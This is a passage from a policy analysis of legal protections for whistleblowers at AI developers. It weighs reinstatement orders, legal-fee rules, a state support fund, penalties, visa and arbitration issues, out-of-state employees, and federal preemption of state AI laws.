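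Going back to work may be miserable for her and worrying for the company, which would have to give access to its most sensitive systems to someone it is fighting in court. Paid leave avoids both problems, although she would lose touch with the work. If she eventually loses, she could reasonably keep her salary, but the company shouldn't have to give $840,000 a year in shares to someone it was entitled to fire.

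> Within 30 days of a worker's request, a court shall order the developer to reinstate her or place her on paid leave if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated against her. The developer shall set aside any awards that would have vested during the case and deliver them if she wins. An appeal does not suspend the order.

While her shares are set aside, she can't sell them to pay a lawyer. California allows courts to make a losing employer pay the worker's legal fees but doesn't require them to. Ganz and Koch want employers who lose to pay the worker's fees, but workers who lose never to pay the employer's. This protection matters a great deal to someone facing a company with an almost unlimited legal budget. A company that defeats a bad claim would still have to pay for its own defence, though a court could make an exception for claims the worker knew were false.

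Even if a law guarantees an award of legal fees, an employee gets the money only after she wins her case. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants and connects employees with lawyers who may work for free. A state could set up a larger fund. If it gave 20 workers a year $100,000 each for lawyers and $140,000 each for six months' lost salary, the fund would cost $4.8 million a year, which the state could raise from large developers. An independent lawyer could check that each claim was plausible, and workers who won could repay the fund from their awards.

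The same fund could pay a fixed reward for a warning that led a company to fix a serious danger, even if nobody had broken the law. This would avoid the main problem with rewards based on a percentage of a fine. But officials would have to judge how serious the danger was, and disappointed employees would probably dispute their decisions. Supporting people who have suffered retaliation seems the better place to start.

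### Penalties and personal liability

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) explains that the bill gave workers the state's penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which had previously gone to the state. LawAI calls the amount meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has $500 million in annual revenue, and $10,000 is 0.002% of that.

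Gitau and colleagues propose up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. For Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, the maximum could be billions of dollars for a single dismissal. A court would rarely impose that much, but the possibility would give Alphabet a strong reason to settle even a weak claim. Counting only revenue from AI products would be fairer, though companies could argue at length about which products those are. A cap of perhaps $50 million would be easier to apply.

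Ganz and Koch would prefer to send penalties to the harmed employee. This makes sense for a $10,000 penalty, but several million dollars on top of full compensation would be a windfall. The state could put most of the money into the support fund, where one $5 million penalty would pay for the year of grants described above.

A penalty on the company may not worry the manager who ordered the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues therefore suggest up to one year in prison for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. The maximum would rise to five years if the offender used force or threats, or if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. They cite laws in Oklahoma and California as precedents, and expect the provision to work mainly through deterrence rather than prosecution.

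The five-year maximum would apply too broadly. Most AI safety reports would concern a substantial and specific danger, so most offences would count as "aggravated". A manager who sincerely believed that an employee had leaked secrets might be afraid to dismiss the employee, even after taking legal advice. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder than meeting the contributing-factor test.

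Personal fines are a milder option, but Gitau and colleagues' limit of $10,000 for an individual is low for this industry. At the tripled share price, someone paid as much as the engineer would earn that in about three days. A state could cap the fine at a year of the manager's pay, including shares, and forbid the company to reimburse it. The fine should apply only to people who knew about the report and meant to punish the employee for it, since a junior manager may have been following instructions.

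### Employees who have already left

Back pay, reinstatement and continued vesting do almost nothing for an engineer who resigned before she reported. She needs protection for the $840,000 in vested shares she still holds, so the parts of the equity clause on tender offers and cancellation matter most to her. Those parts should cover former employees who report after leaving, as well as those the company fired.

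A former employee may also need protection from a lawsuit. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, and at least three years to bring a retaliation claim. A state can grant immunity under its own laws, but it can't protect her from a federal trade secret claim. Penalties and grants for legal fees would help her as much as they help a current employee.

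Her next employer could punish her too. California already forbids an employer to retaliate against someone for a report she made in a former job. Under section 98.6, an applicant whom a company rejects because of protected conduct is entitled to the job and to the wages and benefits she lost. She would have trouble proving it, because companies seldom explain why they reject people. If her old employer had given her a bad reference, she might have better luck suing that company for damages based on the job she lost:

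> A developer that harms a former worker's prospects because of a protected report must compensate her for the pay and awards she would have received from the new employer.

### Visas

Only the federal government can decide who may stay in the United States. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to give whistleblowers on visas permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. The protection would begin when a worker gave credible evidence of retaliation, because a court victory two years later would come too late. They took the idea from the POWER Act, a proposed federal law.

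A state could make retaliation against visa holders more expensive by including the cost of moving abroad in damages. It could also count it as retaliation when a company withdraws or doesn't renew a worker's sponsorship because she made a report. An early order to reinstate her might help most, since a decision within 30 days could arrive before her 60-day deadline for finding another sponsor. But federal immigration officials would decide whether paid leave under a state court's order counted as continued employment, and the state could not overrule them.

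### Compulsory arbitration

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An arbitrator can award the same money, but there is no jury, and the public may never learn what the company did. Ganz and Koch recommend banning such requirements for whistleblowers, but courts would probably strike down a state ban.

California's ban on mandatory arbitration agreements did not cancel agreements that workers had already signed, because the state hoped to avoid a conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. A federal appeals court still found a conflict and blocked the ban in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), because it penalised employers for making agreements that Congress wanted to encourage.

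When an arbitration agreement keeps a worker out of court, a state agency can sometimes sue instead, because it never signed the agreement. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency seek money for a dismissed employee who had agreed to arbitrate. A state could give its attorney general similar power to sue over retaliation and recover the worker's losses. The worker would then depend on officials choosing her case, and they may have time for only a few.

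### Employees in other places

A state's employment law doesn't cover every employee of the companies based there. LawAI notes that California's Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London or an OpenAI engineer in another state might therefore have to rely on another, possibly weaker law, even if an executive in California decided to fire them.

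A legislature could require developers in the state to write the state's whistleblower protections into all their employment contracts. Employees outside the state could then sue for breach of contract. Companies might object that the state was regulating business beyond its borders, and the outcome would be uncertain, particularly for staff in foreign countries. The requirement would be easier to defend if it applied only to people who work on models the company develops or sells in the state.

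### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override most state rules on AI, and the most detailed attempt so far is a draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft would override state laws "related to AI development". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on 4 June, even though Trahan is one of them. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

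President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress, starting with his order of December 2025. The privacy organisation EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC's position is strong where an order has no statute behind it, because a president can't repeal a state law alone. The Justice Department could still ask a court to strike down a state law on other grounds. Wilson Sonsini wrote in July that, given the administration's changing approach to AI, it was far from clear whether the administration would challenge even Illinois's law.

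State AI laws remained in force in early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard. Such a standard could help whistleblowers by setting minimum protections that states can add to, or hurt them by replacing stronger state rules with weaker ones.

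A state can reduce the risk by putting as much as possible into laws that apply to every employer. The equity clause doesn't need to mention AI, because a biotech startup can cancel an employee's shares just as easily. The same is true of the presumption, the early court order and the rule on legal fees. But the legislature would have to persuade many more companies to accept these rules, including some that have nothing to do with AI.
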